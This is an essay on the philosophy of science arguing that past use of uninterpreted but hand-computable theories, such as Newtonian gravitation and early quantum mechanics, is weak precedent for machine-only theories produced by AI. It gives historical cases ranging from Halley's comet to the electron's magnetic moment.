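# Why theories people could compute by hand are a weak precedent for theories only machines can use

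## The argument from past theories and the objection to it

Scientists sometimes use a theory's formalism, its equations and rules, to make predictions while disagreeing about its interpretation, or what the world is like if the theory is true. They have done this for about a century with quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the smallest scales. Such theories have drawn new interest because AI systems now make accurate scientific predictions in ways nobody can follow, and may one day produce whole theories that no human understands. Some scientists see nothing wrong with that. One argument for their view, the argument from precedent, is that people have successfully used theories before anyone could say what the theories meant, so a lack of human understanding need not stop anyone from using theories that AI systems produce.

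The objection to the argument from past theories is that people could work out what those theories predicted by hand. Physicists were puzzled by quantum mechanics, but some of them could still derive its predictions with pen and paper. Nobody could do that with a theory that only AI systems can handle.

### Calculating without knowing what it means

A polarizing filter, the kind in some sunglasses, shows how formalism, interpretation and prediction differ. Light consists of particles called photons, and each photon in a polarized beam has a direction of polarization at right angles to its path. In the formalism of quantum mechanics, the probability that such a photon gets through the filter is the square of the cosine of the angle between the photon's polarization and the filter's axis. At 60 degrees the cosine is 1/2 and its square is 1/4, so of 10,000 photons about 2,500 should get through.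 That number is a prediction, which a person can derive in a few seconds and test with a detector behind the filter.

None of this settles what the 1/4 means. It might measure a real chance in nature, with no fact about whether a photon will pass until it meets the filter. Every photon might instead carry a hidden property that fixes the outcome in advance, so that the fraction measures only human ignorance. Or both outcomes might happen, in branches of reality that no longer affect one another. These rival interpretations all predict 2,500. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020) points out that physics has the most stringently tested theories in science, yet quantum mechanics has no generally accepted interpretation.

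Many physicists took the dispute as a reason to get on with the calculations. People often credit the motto for this attitude, "Shut up and calculate!", to Richard Feynman. *Shut up and let me think* (2013) traces it instead to Mermin, who was himself unsure whether he had coined it, and argues that it is very bad advice that does nothing for progress. So even the claim that things went well is disputed. The objection from hand computation does not depend on this criticism, because it concerns what made it possible for physicists to do well with a theory they could not interpret.

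### What the advocates appeal to

People who appeal to the past cite different parts of it, and the clearest cases come from physics. James Clerk Maxwell reached his equations for electricity and magnetism using an imagined mechanism of "molecular vortices". Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, recall that physicists later dropped the mechanism and kept the equations. They also mention Max Planck's early formula for the light that hot bodies give off, which fitted the data before anyone had the principles to explain it.

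Shalyt and colleagues are not advocates themselves, since they want AI systems that help to build explicit, falsifiable theories. But they consider what they call a provocative possibility, that some AI discoveries may rest on new kinds of mathematics that AI systems can pass to one another but cannot explain to people. In that case, "attempts at human understanding might just slow down progress". They can point to existing systems such as GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. Systems of this kind learn from very large datasets and often beat the older programs that solve physical equations, but they contain no explicit statement of how fluids move.

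A second version of the appeal is about tools. In *AI's black box problem*, Malone describes how physicists moved from calculating by hand to using slide rules and then computers. Each change brought fears about lost skills but widened the range of questions physicists could ask. Malone thinks AI may be the next step in that progression, though she adds that no earlier tool could suggest ideas. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) raise the same point as an objection to their own view that science must preserve human understanding. Most physicists could not derive the results behind their own instruments, and hardly anyone who uses a statistics program still does its calculations on paper. According to the objection, science has coped with those losses, so it should be able to cope with AI.

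Heidari and Mohseni note that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and still use lithium that way. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* gives a similar example, the diabetes drug metformin, which patients have taken for over 70 years. These cases differ from Maxwell's equations because doctors had no formalism to compute with and relied on what happened to patients. Carter doubts that the metformin case carries over to AI, since the drug came out of a long chain of human work, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and AI-generated science may have no such chain behind it.

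The boldest advocate is the physicist Schwartz (2022), who thinks in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* that the wish to understand AI's results in human terms reflects a bias in favour of our own species. His example is recognising top quarks, which are unstable particles, from the debris they decay into. The traditional method looks for features physicists expect, such as signs of another particle called the W boson. A neural network that learns from simulated collisions without this guidance does significantly better. Physicists can extract a few understandable features from the network, but it always outperforms those features alone, and Schwartz expects the gap to grow. The precedent he cites is much broader than uninterpreted theories. Astronomy and geology have already forced people to accept that they are not at the centre of things, and he sees giving up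 on human understanding as one more such step.

The strongest form of the argument rests on the physics cases. Careful people have used some of the most successful theories in science well for decades without understanding what they mean. Whether a prediction comes true does not depend on who or what produced the theory. So if an AI system's theory predicts as reliably as quantum mechanics does, the fact that no human can say what it means is no better a reason to reject it than it was for quantum mechanics.

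Some writers doubt that the past was like this. In *After science*, Evans and Duede describe the present as an inversion in which the human ability to control nature is starting to outpace human understanding of it. If that is new, history supports the argument less than its advocates suppose. The objection below is narrower. Scientists did use theories they could not interpret, but they could still compute with them by hand.

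### The objection in three premises

The objection concerns machine-only theories, which are predictive frameworks that no human can, in practice, run, check or apply without an AI system. Running a theory means deriving its predictions, checking it means testing whether they are correct, and applying it means deciding where and how to use it. People compute a theory by hand when they derive its predictions, alone or in teams, using at most pen, tables and desk calculators.

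1. *The historical premise.* In every past case in which scientists used an uninterpreted theory, some people could derive predictions from the formalism by hand.
2. *The relevance premise.* This ability is part of what made it reasonable to use an uninterpreted theory.
3. *The difference premise.* Machine-only theories lack this feature, since no human can derive their predictions.

It follows that the past success of uninterpreted theories is weak precedent for machine-only ones.

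The premises are limited to "some people" because most users of quantum mechanics never worked out a hard case themselves. The objection requires only that somebody could have, and that the rest could turn to that person or learn the method.

Two recent works come close to stating the objection. Heidari and Mohseni reply to the question about statistical software that when individuals stopped doing a task, the understanding it required usually passed to other people, such as specialists and toolmakers, whereas AI can take over a task without any human having that understanding. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) responds to the complaint that theories have always been technically hard by arguing that AI brings a different risk, of theories that predict accurately but rest on no reasoning that would let scientists "argue about them, extend them, or know when they break". Both works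 are about understanding in a broad sense. Computing a theory by hand requires less, since a person can do it while understanding very little, which is why it is relevant to theories that nobody could interpret.

The precedent is weak, rather than worthless, because an argument from precedent relies on likeness and loses strength with each relevant difference. A century of flights with pilots aboard is some evidence that an aircraft with nobody aboard would fly safely, since the aerodynamics are the same, but the evidence is weaker because nobody aboard could take the controls. Similarly, a machine-only theory could share a good deal with early quantum mechanics, above all a record of correct predictions without an agreed meaning. Under the relevance premise, hand computation was only *part* of what justified the earlier practice, so the rest may still count for something. If hand computation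 were the whole justification, there would be no precedent, and if it were a mere convenience, the argument from precedent would keep its full strength.

The conclusion is also compatible with using machine-only theories. There may be good reasons to use them, such as a long run of successful tests, but those reasons would have to be strong enough with little support from the history of physics.

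The three premises call for different kinds of evidence. The historical premise is a claim about every case, so a single clear exception refutes it as stated. Whether it is true depends on who computed what by hand, from logarithm tables to the hydrogen atom, and on whether scientists already use theories that need electronic computers. Historical evidence alone cannot settle the relevance premise, because people may have had an ability that did not justify their practice. That premise depends on what hand computation gave people who could not interpret a theory, and on whether they could get the same from checking results they cannot derive, or from relying on an AI system as they rely on a human expert. The difference premise is true of machine-only theories by definition, but it is an open question which AI-made theories would fit the definition, and whether someone could turn such a theory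 into one that humans can compute with.

### Opacity, and what changed in the 1940s

The closest published statement of the historical premise comes from a dispute about computer simulation. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had claimed that simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied that it pushes humans away from their central place in acquiring knowledge.

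A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. Opacity of the first kind is very common. A student who looks up a cosine in a printed table does not know how the compilers got it, but the student could learn the method and recalculate the value, so the opacity is not essential. Which elements are relevant also varies. Humphreys remarks that a step in a proof may be an important part of the justification for one mathematician and too trivial to mention for another.

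Simulations are different because they involve so much computation. Suppose a program performs a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) arithmetic operations, which is not many for a modern computer. A person checking one operation per second without rest would need about 32 million years, and a million people sharing the job would need about 32 years. Humphreys concludes that no person or group of people can in practice reproduce or understand the computations in most simulations.

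Before the 1940s, Humphreys writes, theoretical science had not been able to automate the process from theory to application in a way that made the details of parts of it "completely inaccessible to humans". He places two turning points in the middle of that decade. One was the first use of electronic computers for Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling. The other was John Mauchly's suggestion that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, could handle difference equations, which approximate continuous change by small steps, as well as routine arithmetic. Humphreys does not vouch for the recollection behind the Mauchly story, and he considers the exact date unimportant.

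If Humphreys is right, then before the 1940s people could follow every step used to draw a prediction from a theory, and scientists went without the prediction when the equations were too hard. This claim is close to the historical premise, but broader in that it covers all theories, not only uninterpreted ones. However, it covers only the period before the 1940s. The historical premise also has to hold for the decades after that, when, by Humphreys's own account, computation in one field after another went beyond what people could do.

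His paper also bears on an easy reply to the objection. A neural network is a great deal of multiplication and addition, so someone with enough time and paper could work through it by hand. The philosopher Manfred Stöckler had made a similar claim about simulations, that people could in principle work out everything in them without computers. Humphreys calls this a philosophical fantasy. A prediction has to arrive before the event, so a weather model that took a million years to run could not forecast the weather. For the same reason, the definition of a machine-only theory refers to what humans can do in practice.

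Neural networks add a difficulty beyond the length of the computation. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) reports that Humphreys, in later work, called them representationally opaque, meaning that nobody can tell how a network represents the thing it makes predictions about. In a traditional simulation, people at least wrote the equations. But neither kind of opacity shows that a result is untrustworthy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) repeats a familiar point about scientific instruments, that people can have good grounds to trust a method, such as microscopy, without understanding how it works.

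### Science done partly or wholly by machines

Humphreys also distinguished two situations that discussions of AI in science tend to conflate. In the *hybrid scenario*, machines do at least part of the science and humans deal with the results. In the *automated scenario*, machines do all of it. The difference matters to him because the limits of human minds constrain only the hybrid scenario, where the people who build a simulation have to balance what suits the computer against what suits the human who will read its output. He found the automated scenario more interesting philosophically, but he expected the hybrid one to last for the near term and confined his paper to it.

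The objection from hand computation belongs to the hybrid scenario, because it concerns whether *people* may reasonably rely on a theory, which presupposes that they still use it, to choose a drug or design a bridge. Schwartz, who looks forward to reading research by AI systems as it advances beyond his "cognitive horizon", imagines something closer to the automated scenario, where people mostly watch. A machine-only theory could arise in either scenario. In the hybrid one, it would put human users in a position that, if the historical premise is true, no users of an uninterpreted theory have been in before. Nobody is fully in that position yet. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific discovery, still finds a gap between solving well-defined problems and making discoveries that fundamentally change scientific views, and it treats theoretical frameworks that humans cannot evaluate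 as something that may come later.

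## Who computed what by hand, from logarithm tables to the hydrogen atom

The historical premise requires that people derived predictions from the formalism, not just that they did the sums, so the lack of electronic computers before the 1940s does not guarantee that it holds for the earlier period. It could have failed where people followed rules that nobody could justify, as Oliver Heaviside did when he solved electrical problems in the 1890s. It could also have failed where organizers divided a calculation so finely that those doing the arithmetic had no idea what it was for, as happened a century earlier when Gaspard de Prony employed people who knew only elementary arithmetic to fill huge tables of logarithms. A few cases cannot establish a claim about every case, but these are among the most likely places to find an exception.

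### The return of Halley's comet

Under Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, two bodies attract each other with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The law does not explain how one body can pull on another across empty space, and Newton declined to offer a cause in the *Principia*. This left a gap in the law's interpretation, though a narrower one than in quantum mechanics, because nobody disputed what the symbols for mass, distance and time stood for.

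In 1705 Edmond Halley announced that the comet of 1682 was the same one seen in 1531 and 1607, and that it would return in 1758 or 1759. He could not be more exact because its earlier returns had come after 75 and 76 years. Messier, an astronomer who watched for the comet in Paris, wrote in *A Memoir, Containing the History of the Return of the Famous Comet* that Halley attributed the difference to the pull of the planets. The comet had spent several months near Jupiter in 1681, and that alone would have changed the length of its next orbit.

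To find the date, the calculators had to work out the planets' pull along the whole orbit. No exact formula exists for three bodies that all attract one another, so they had to work in small steps. At each step, they found the positions of the comet, the Sun and Jupiter, calculated the forces from the distances, and estimated how much those forces changed the comet's motion. They did the same for Saturn. They had to cover earlier revolutions as well as the latest, because they wanted to find how much longer the new period would be than the old one.

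According to MacTutor's *Nicole-Reine Etable de Labrière Lepaute*, the work began in June 1757, when the young astronomer Joseph de Lalande took the problem to the mathematician Alexis Clairaut. Clairaut planned the computation, and Lalande brought in Nicole-Reine Lepaute to help carry it out. Cosmos' *The comet calculator* quotes Lalande's later recollection of calculating from dawn to dusk for six months, sometimes through meals.

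In November 1758 Clairaut told the Paris Academy of Sciences that the comet's period would be about 618 days longer than the previous one, which put its closest approach to the Sun in the middle of April 1759. He warned that the small quantities he had neglected might shift the date by a month. The comet made its closest approach on 13 March, about a month before the predicted date and, on a strict count, a day or two outside his margin. Most sources give Clairaut's date as 15 April, although the Victorian historian Whewell gives 13 April.

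An error of 33 days is about a tenth of one percent of an orbit of more than 76 years, but anybody could have guessed the period to within a year or two from the earlier returns. The three calculators added the effect of the planets, which they put at 618 days. It was actually about 585, so they were wrong by roughly 6 percent on the quantity they had set out to find, which is still impressive for pen and paper. According to the biographical entry *Clairaut, Alexis-Claude*, Clairaut later moved the date to 4 April by neglecting fewer small quantities, and then to the last day of March by a different method. He made both improvements after the comet had passed, so they count for less as predictions.

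Clairaut had good reason to be cautious about approximations. In November 1747 he had told the Academy that Newton's law was wrong, because it seemed to yield only half of the observed drift in the Moon's orbit, and had proposed adding a term to the law to make up the difference. Leonhard Euler and Jean d'Alembert had found the same discrepancy. Clairaut then discovered that it came from his own approximations, and in May 1749 he withdrew the claim. He could find the error because he had made the approximations himself and could go back over them.

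Euler and d'Alembert could also do work of this kind, and Messier mentions a Dutch astronomer, Dirk Klinkenberg, who had already plotted fourteen possible paths for the comet, each assuming a different date. By the nineteenth century, predicting planetary positions was an ordinary job. Daston's *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* describes Edwin Dunkin, who started at the Greenwich observatory in 1838 at seventeen. On his first morning someone handed him a book of printed forms, and he began working out the position of Mercury with very little instruction. The discovery of Neptune a few years later was the most celebrated success of Newton's theory, but Dunkin is nearly as good an example for the historical premise, because he was a teenager calculating the predictions of a theory whose central force nobody could explain.

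### Heaviside's unjustified rules

Heaviside, a self-taught English electrical engineer, knew what his equations described, but he solved them by steps he could not prove were valid.

Suppose someone connects a battery to a coil and a resistor at time zero. The current *i* obeys the equation L·di/dt + R·i = V, where V is the voltage, R the resistance, and L the inductance, which measures how strongly the coil opposes a change in the current. Heaviside wrote *p* for the instruction "take the rate of change" and then handled *p* as though it were a number. The equation becomes (Lp + R)i = V, and dividing gives

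i = V/(R + Lp) = (V/R) × [R/(Lp) − (R/(Lp))² + (R/(Lp))³ − …]

Since *p* means differentiate, he took 1/*p* to mean integrate, starting from time zero. So 1/*p* becomes *t*, 1/*p*² becomes *t*²/2, 1/*p*³ becomes *t*³/6, and the series turns into

i = (V/R) × [Rt/L − (Rt/L)²/2 + (Rt/L)³/6 − …] = (V/R) × (1 − e^(−Rt/L))

This is the right answer. The current climbs towards V/R and is 63 percent of the way there after a time L/R. But dividing by an instruction to differentiate is strange, and problems about long telegraph cables produce something stranger, the square root of *p*, which seems to mean differentiating half a time. Heaviside worked out what this had to mean by comparing his result with one he could get from Joseph Fourier's established methods.

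The Royal Society published two of Heaviside's papers on operational calculus in 1893 and rejected a third after a hostile referee's report. Heaviside answered such critics that he did not refuse his dinner just because he did not fully understand digestion. Thomas Bromwich justified much of the method in 1916, more than twenty years after Heaviside's papers.

The gap was in the mathematics rather than in what the theory described, so the case is not a clean example of an uninterpreted theory. It does show how little people need to understand to compute by hand. An engineer could learn Heaviside's rules, get an answer, and confirm it by substituting it into the original equation, without knowing why dividing by *p* was allowed.

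### The red line of hydrogen

Quantum mechanics is the case that matters most to the argument from precedent. Its first serious test was hydrogen, for which physicists already knew the answer. Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths, and in 1913 Niels Bohr calculated them from a model in which the electron circles the nucleus in certain permitted orbits. By 1925 physicists were giving up that model, which failed for atoms with more than one electron, but the new theory still had to give the correct wavelengths for hydrogen.

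Wolfgang Pauli calculated the energy levels of hydrogen by hand, using the version of quantum mechanics that Werner Heisenberg had begun in the summer of 1925. It represents an electron's position and momentum by infinite arrays of numbers called matrices, and has no wave function. Pauli looked for quantities that stay constant in a hydrogen atom. He used energy, angular momentum and a quantity from the theory of planetary orbits, an arrow that points along the long axis of the ellipse. He worked out how the matrices for these quantities multiply, and found that the multiplication rules permit only energies of −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. (An electronvolt is a unit of energy suited to single atoms, and the minus sign means the electron is bound.) He had the result by early November 1925, about three months after Heisenberg sent off his first paper, and published it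 in 1926.

Erwin Schrödinger reached the same energies in January 1926 by a route that looks quite different. His equation is about a wave function, written ψ, which takes a value at each point in space. He needed some help with the mathematics from his colleague Hermann Weyl, but the lowest energy takes only a few lines. If ψ depends only on the distance *r* from the nucleus, with distances in nanometres and energies in electronvolts, the equation is

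−0.0381 × (ψ″ + 2ψ′/r) − (1.44/r) × ψ = E × ψ

where ψ′ is the slope of ψ and ψ″ the rate at which the slope changes. The first term on the left stands for the electron's energy of motion, the 1.44/r for the attraction of the nucleus, and E for the total energy.

1. Guess that ψ dies away with distance as e^(−r/a), for some length *a* still to be found. Then ψ′ = −ψ/a and ψ″ = ψ/a².
2. Put these into the equation and divide through by ψ. This leaves −0.0381/a² + 0.0762/(a·r) − 1.44/r = E.
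3. E is a fixed number, so the two terms containing *r* must cancel. That requires a = 0.0762/1.44 = 0.0529 nanometres.
4. What remains is E = −0.0381/0.0529², which is −13.6 electronvolts.

The higher levels take more work and come out at −13.6/n². From there the colour of the red line follows by arithmetic.

5. The third level is −13.6/9 = −1.51 electronvolts and the second is −13.6/4 = −3.40.
6. An atom that drops from the third to the second gives off the difference, 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9) = 1.89 electronvolts, as one photon.
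7. The wavelength of a photon in nanometres is 1,240 divided by its energy in electronvolts, and 1,240/1.89 is about 656.

Hydrogen does have a strong red line at about 656 nanometres. The drop from the fourth level to the second releases 2.55 electronvolts as light at 486 nanometres, which is the blue-green line.

None of the seven steps requires anyone to say what ψ is. It enters as a guess in step 1 and is divided out in step 2. The steps do require two assumptions to connect the formalism with the laboratory, that E is the energy of the atom and that the light carries off the difference in energy between two levels. All the rival interpretations accept both.

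Schrödinger's conditions on ψ did not depend on the modern interpretation of it. At most negative energies, the solutions that behave well near the nucleus grow without limit far away from it, and he got his separate levels by discarding them. Physicists now usually justify this by saying that the square of ψ gives the probability of finding the electron at a place, and probabilities cannot grow without limit. But Max Born proposed that reading only in the summer of 1926. Schrödinger had simply required ψ to stay finite, and he was then inclined to think of it as some kind of vibration in the atom, which hardly anybody believes today. I think Pauli's derivation is more decisive evidence than the dates, since he got the same levels from a formalism without ψ.

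Hydrogen is unusually easy to compute because it has one electron and an exact solution. Helium has two electrons that repel each other and no exact solution, and the older orbit models had failed on it. If people could have computed only hydrogen by hand, the claim that they could derive the predictions of quantum mechanics would be rather weak.

The Norwegian physicist Egil Hylleraas took up helium in Göttingen, where Born worked. He used the fact that the energy calculated from any guess for ψ in Schrödinger's equation is never lower than the true lowest energy. Someone working by hand can therefore put adjustable numbers into the guess and tune them until the energy stops falling. In the simplest version, each electron gets the hydrogen-like function from step 1, with the nuclear charge Z as the adjustable number, and the energy is 27.2 × (Z² − 27Z/8) electronvolts. The real charge of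 the nucleus, Z = 2, gives −74.8. The lowest energy, −77.5, comes at Z = 27/16, as if each electron partly hid the nucleus from the other. The measured value is −79.0.

An error of 1.5 electronvolts is only 2 percent of the total, but it is nearly the energy of a photon of red light, which makes it far too large for work on spectra. Hylleraas's first attempt to reduce it, in 1928, still left a gap. In 1929 he put the distance between the two electrons directly into the guess, and with six terms he came within about a hundredth of an electronvolt of the value from modern computers. He did this with a desk calculating machine, which still counts as hand computation, at a time when physicists had not agreed on what ψ was.

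### De Prony's divided labour

Pauli and Hylleraas understood every step of their calculations, but most of the people who made de Prony's tables did not understand theirs. This makes the tables a harder case for this report's argument, even though logarithms themselves are well understood.

The French revolutionaries wanted to divide the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90, to match the metric system, which required new trigonometric tables. De Prony, an engineer who ran the land survey office, took on the job. He said he got the idea for his method from Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, in which each worker performs one small operation.

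His method relied on differences. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each of those differences is 2 more than the one before. Anyone who knows this can extend the table by addition alone. The next difference is 9 plus 2, or 11, so the next square is 25 plus 11, or 36. For logarithms and sines, the differences never become exactly constant, but over a short stretch, taking differences of differences several times gives numbers that are nearly constant. A mathematician can therefore work out a starting row, and somebody who can add and subtract can fill in the rest of the page.

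De Prony split his staff into three groups. A handful of mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulas. *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* describes a second group of seven or eight calculators who knew mathematical analysis. They turned the formulas into starting values, handed out the sheets and checked them when they came back. Everyone else added and subtracted, doing about a thousand operations a day.

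In 1801 de Prony recalled that sixty or eighty people had done the arithmetic, and in 1832 he recalled 150 to 200. But Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, went through the payrolls and thinks there were probably never more than 20 or 25. The popular story that they were hairdressers thrown out of work by the Revolution may be true of only two or three. The work ran from 1793 to about the middle of 1796, and two separate teams did all the computing. They produced 600 results a day, according to a contemporary report. Roegel estimates that the work took about 8,000 days of labour, which 16 people could do in 500 days. The tables filled 17 large volumes, and nobody ever published them in full.

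De Prony also claimed that the least intelligent workers produced the sheets with the fewest errors. Daston recounts that this greatly impressed Charles Babbage, who concluded that a machine could do the same work. De Prony was unreliable about numbers, so the claim deserves some caution. Roegel found that the instructions appear to have left a good deal unspecified, so the work was less mechanical than in the legend.

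### One person or a team

None of the people doing the additions could have derived the values in those tables on their own. They could produce the next number on the sheet, but could not explain why it was a logarithm. On the blog digressionsimpressions, *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* argues that this did not make the process opaque in Humphreys's sense, because a master mathematician could in principle check every step, even though each worker saw only one.

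The historical premise should not require that one person did everything. The comet calculation took three people about six months, and one person working alone would have been lucky to finish before the comet arrived. Sometimes one person did do the whole job. Daston describes how the British Nautical Almanac office used to ask W. F. Doaken to "Do the Moon Transit", and four or five months later had copy ready for the printer. When the office brought in calculating machines around 1930, it split the same job among six or seven people with 100 or more sets of instructions. The predictions were no less derivable, because someone still had to write the instructions and knew how the parts fitted together.

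On the other hand, the premise would be too weak if it required only that a group of people could do the arithmetic. If de Prony's workers had received their starting rows from an unknown sender, they could still have filled the same volumes. But if a column had come out wrong, they could not have told whether the error was in the addition or in the formula, and they could not have extended the tables to a new function. A small neural network would put people in the same position. A few dozen clerks could compute its prediction by hand in an afternoon, but it might be that nobody knew why the calculation gives a good answer.

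So "some people" is best read as a person who grasps the whole method, or a team with at least one such member. That person knows how each step follows from the formalism and can redo or correct any part of it. Grasping the method takes less than understanding the theory. Hylleraas grasped his method without an agreed account of ψ, Clairaut without a cause for gravity, and Heaviside without a proof that his rules were sound. On this reading, all the cases here fit the premise, including de Prony's tables, where a few people at the top understood the method.

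They also fit because people went without whatever they could not compute, as Humphreys observed of science before the 1940s. Before 1929, nobody had an accurate energy for helium from quantum mechanics, so nobody relied on one.

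## Theories that already need electronic computers

Before electronic computers, scientists did without predictions they couldn't work out by hand. For decades now, they have relied on predictions that no person has derived or could derive by hand, and they started long before anyone worried about AI. This is a serious problem for the historical premise, which allows no exceptions.

A theory that needs a computer is not always an exception to the premise, which concerns uninterpreted theories. Nobody disputes that the equations behind a weather forecast describe air, heat and water. The exceptions have to come from fields like quantum physics, where they are easy to find. Humphreys notes that chemists can calculate energy levels directly from quantum mechanics for only the smallest molecules, so what their computers can handle limits which approximations they use. Weather still comes first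 here because someone tried to do the whole job by hand before machines took it over.

### Weather by hand and by machine

In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, which contained a worked forecast for central Europe on 20 May 1910. He had done much of the arithmetic while serving with an ambulance unit in France during the First World War. His method resembled Clairaut's for the comet. He divided the air into columns and layers, took the pressure, wind and temperature of each from observations, and used the equations of motion and heat to find how fast each quantity was changing. He then assumed that these rates stayed constant for six hours.

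Richardson calculated a pressure rise of 145 hectopascals for a place near Munich, where the barometer hardly moved. His error was larger than the usual difference in pressure between a deep storm and settled fine weather.

Richardson blamed the wind observations, but they were only part of the problem. Decades later the Irish meteorologist Peter Lynch repeated the forecast on a computer and got almost exactly Richardson's number, so the arithmetic was sound. The error came from the starting values, in which wind and pressure were further out of balance than they are in the real atmosphere. In the equations, such an imbalance sets off fast waves that push the pressure up and down within hours. Richardson had in effect found the slope of one of these waves and assumed the pressure would keep changing at that rate for six hours. When Lynch smoothed the starting values to remove the fast waves,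 the same equations gave a small and believable change.

Richardson's case suggests that computing by hand does not protect people from error. He could inspect every line of his working, as Clairaut could, but he still did not find the fault. Lynch could repeat the calculation only because Richardson had published his working in full.

The other obstacle was speed. Richardson guessed that 64,000 people would have to calculate to keep pace with the world's weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) traces computer simulation to meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War. In 1950 Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann used ENIAC to make the first weather forecasts by electronic computer. They treated the atmosphere as a single layer and used an equation that left out the fast waves. A 24-hour forecast took about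 24 hours to compute.

People could still have done those calculations by hand. The four forecasts together took about a million multiplications and divisions. One person with a desk calculator, doing one every 15 seconds, would have needed about two working years. Fifty people could have finished in a couple of weeks, but the weather being forecast would have long since passed. Modern weather models require so much more arithmetic that no team could work through one of their forecasts.

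### The magnetism of the electron

Physicists still disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, and that disagreement extends to quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electric charge. The theory is also one of the most precisely tested in science, so it is the kind of theory the argument from precedent relies on. One person could once calculate its most famous prediction by hand, but the calculation now takes a supercomputer.

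An electron behaves like a tiny magnet. Dirac's equation gives the strength of this magnet as exactly 2 in suitable units. In the late 1940s Foley and Kusch measured it more carefully and found 2 × 1.00119, with an uncertainty of 0.00005 in the second number. Physicists call the excess over 1 in that number the anomalous magnetic moment. Wittig (2025), in *Lepton anomalous magnetic moments*, describes Schwinger's 1948 calculation of it as a triumph for the new theory of quantum electrodynamics. Schwinger found that it should be α/2π, where α, about 1/137, measures the strength of electromagnetism. This equals about 0.00116, which is within the experimental uncertainty.

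Schwinger's result is only the start of a series:

excess = 0.5 × (α/π) − 0.328 × (α/π)² + 1.181 × (α/π)³ − 1.912 × (α/π)⁴ + 5.9 × (α/π)⁵ + …

To find each coefficient, physicists draw every diagram with a given number of closed loops. Each diagram shows one way for the electron to give off and reabsorb photons, and stands for an integral. The coefficient is the sum of these integrals. With each additional loop, the contribution gets much smaller but takes much more work to calculate.

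| Loops | Diagrams | Contribution, in trillionths (rounded) | How people got the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,161,410,000 | By hand, 1948 |
| 2 | 7 | −1,772,000 | By hand, wrongly in 1950 and correctly in 1957 |
| 3 | 72 | 14,800 | By computer, approximately in the 1970s and exactly in 1996 |
| 4 | 891 | −56 | By computer, approximately from 1981 and to over 1,000 digits in 2017 |
| 5 | 12,672 | 0.4 | By computer, approximately, from 2012 |

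Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll published the two-loop coefficient in 1950 as −2.973, about nine times too large. They almost certainly worked by hand. Todorov (2018) writes in *From Euler's play with infinite series to the anomalous magnetic moment* that they used the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, but that machine did not come into service until the early 1950s.

Their error lasted until a new measurement in 1956 put the excess at about 0.001168, compared with their theoretical value of 0.001145. According to Todorov, the mismatch led André Petermann in Geneva to recheck the calculation, and he found a mistake in one of the integrals. Schwinger noticed separately that the result broke a mathematical limit he had worked out, and he gave the problem to his student Charles Sommerfield. In 1957 Petermann and Sommerfield independently arrived at −0.328. Kroll said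 in 1986 that the errors had been arithmetic, and that in a complicated calculation a theorist must be as careful as an experimenter keeping dirt out of the apparatus.

People needed computers for the three-loop calculation. Some of the 72 diagrams took about thirty years to solve exactly, and the effort helped bring about computer algebra, in which programs manipulate formulas instead of numbers. But people could check the approximate and exact results against each other. Volkov (2024), in *Calculation of the total 10-th order QED contribution*, recalls that the best approximate value of the 1970s was 1.195 ± 0.026, and the exact value found in 1996 was 1.181. The two methods also agreed at four loops.

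No exact value is known at five loops. A Japanese group and its collaborator Toichiro Kinoshita published the first complete estimate in 2012, and for years nobody outside the group verified it. Sergey Volkov then recalculated it by a different method. His result agreed closely with the group's for the diagrams that contain closed electron loops, but for the 6,354 diagrams without them he got 6.83 ± 0.06, while the group had 7.67 ± 0.16. The gap was about five times the combined uncertainty, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

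Both sides had estimated the integrals by Monte Carlo methods, using huge numbers of random points. Nobody knew the right answer, and experiment could not provide it. The gap between the calculations shifts the predicted excess by only about 0.06 trillionths, in the units of the table, which is less than half the uncertainty of the best measurement. The prediction also depends on the value of α, and the two most precise measurements of α disagree by enough to shift the prediction more than twenty times as far.

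Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of the tenth-order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*, therefore compared the calculations piece by piece. Their group had combined the 6,354 diagrams into 389 integrals, while Volkov had evaluated 3,213 diagrams one at a time. Because the methods handle infinities differently, they should give different numbers for the same piece. The theory predicts the size of this difference from results with fewer loops, which are known very accurately. For the first piece, the two calculations differed by −0.7418, give or take 0.0063, and the predicted difference was −0.7385. The comparison found no clear fault in any of the 389 pieces.

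In 98 integrals with a common structure, however, the small differences tended to have the same sign and added up to about 1, which accounted for the discrepancy. Aoyama and colleagues ran those integrals again with many more points, which took about 32 million core-hours, or more than 3,600 years on a single processor core. The new value was lower for 85 of the 98, and the total fell to 6.80, give or take 0.13, which agrees with Volkov's result. A 2025 review, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, treats the two results as independent and averages them.

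Petermann identified the integral that Karplus and Kroll had got wrong. Aoyama and colleagues could only narrow the discrepancy down to a group of integrals, which they computed more thoroughly. They attribute the old discrepancy to an unknown bias in the numerical integration, so people settled the disagreement by directing machines, without learning exactly what had gone wrong.

### The mass of the proton

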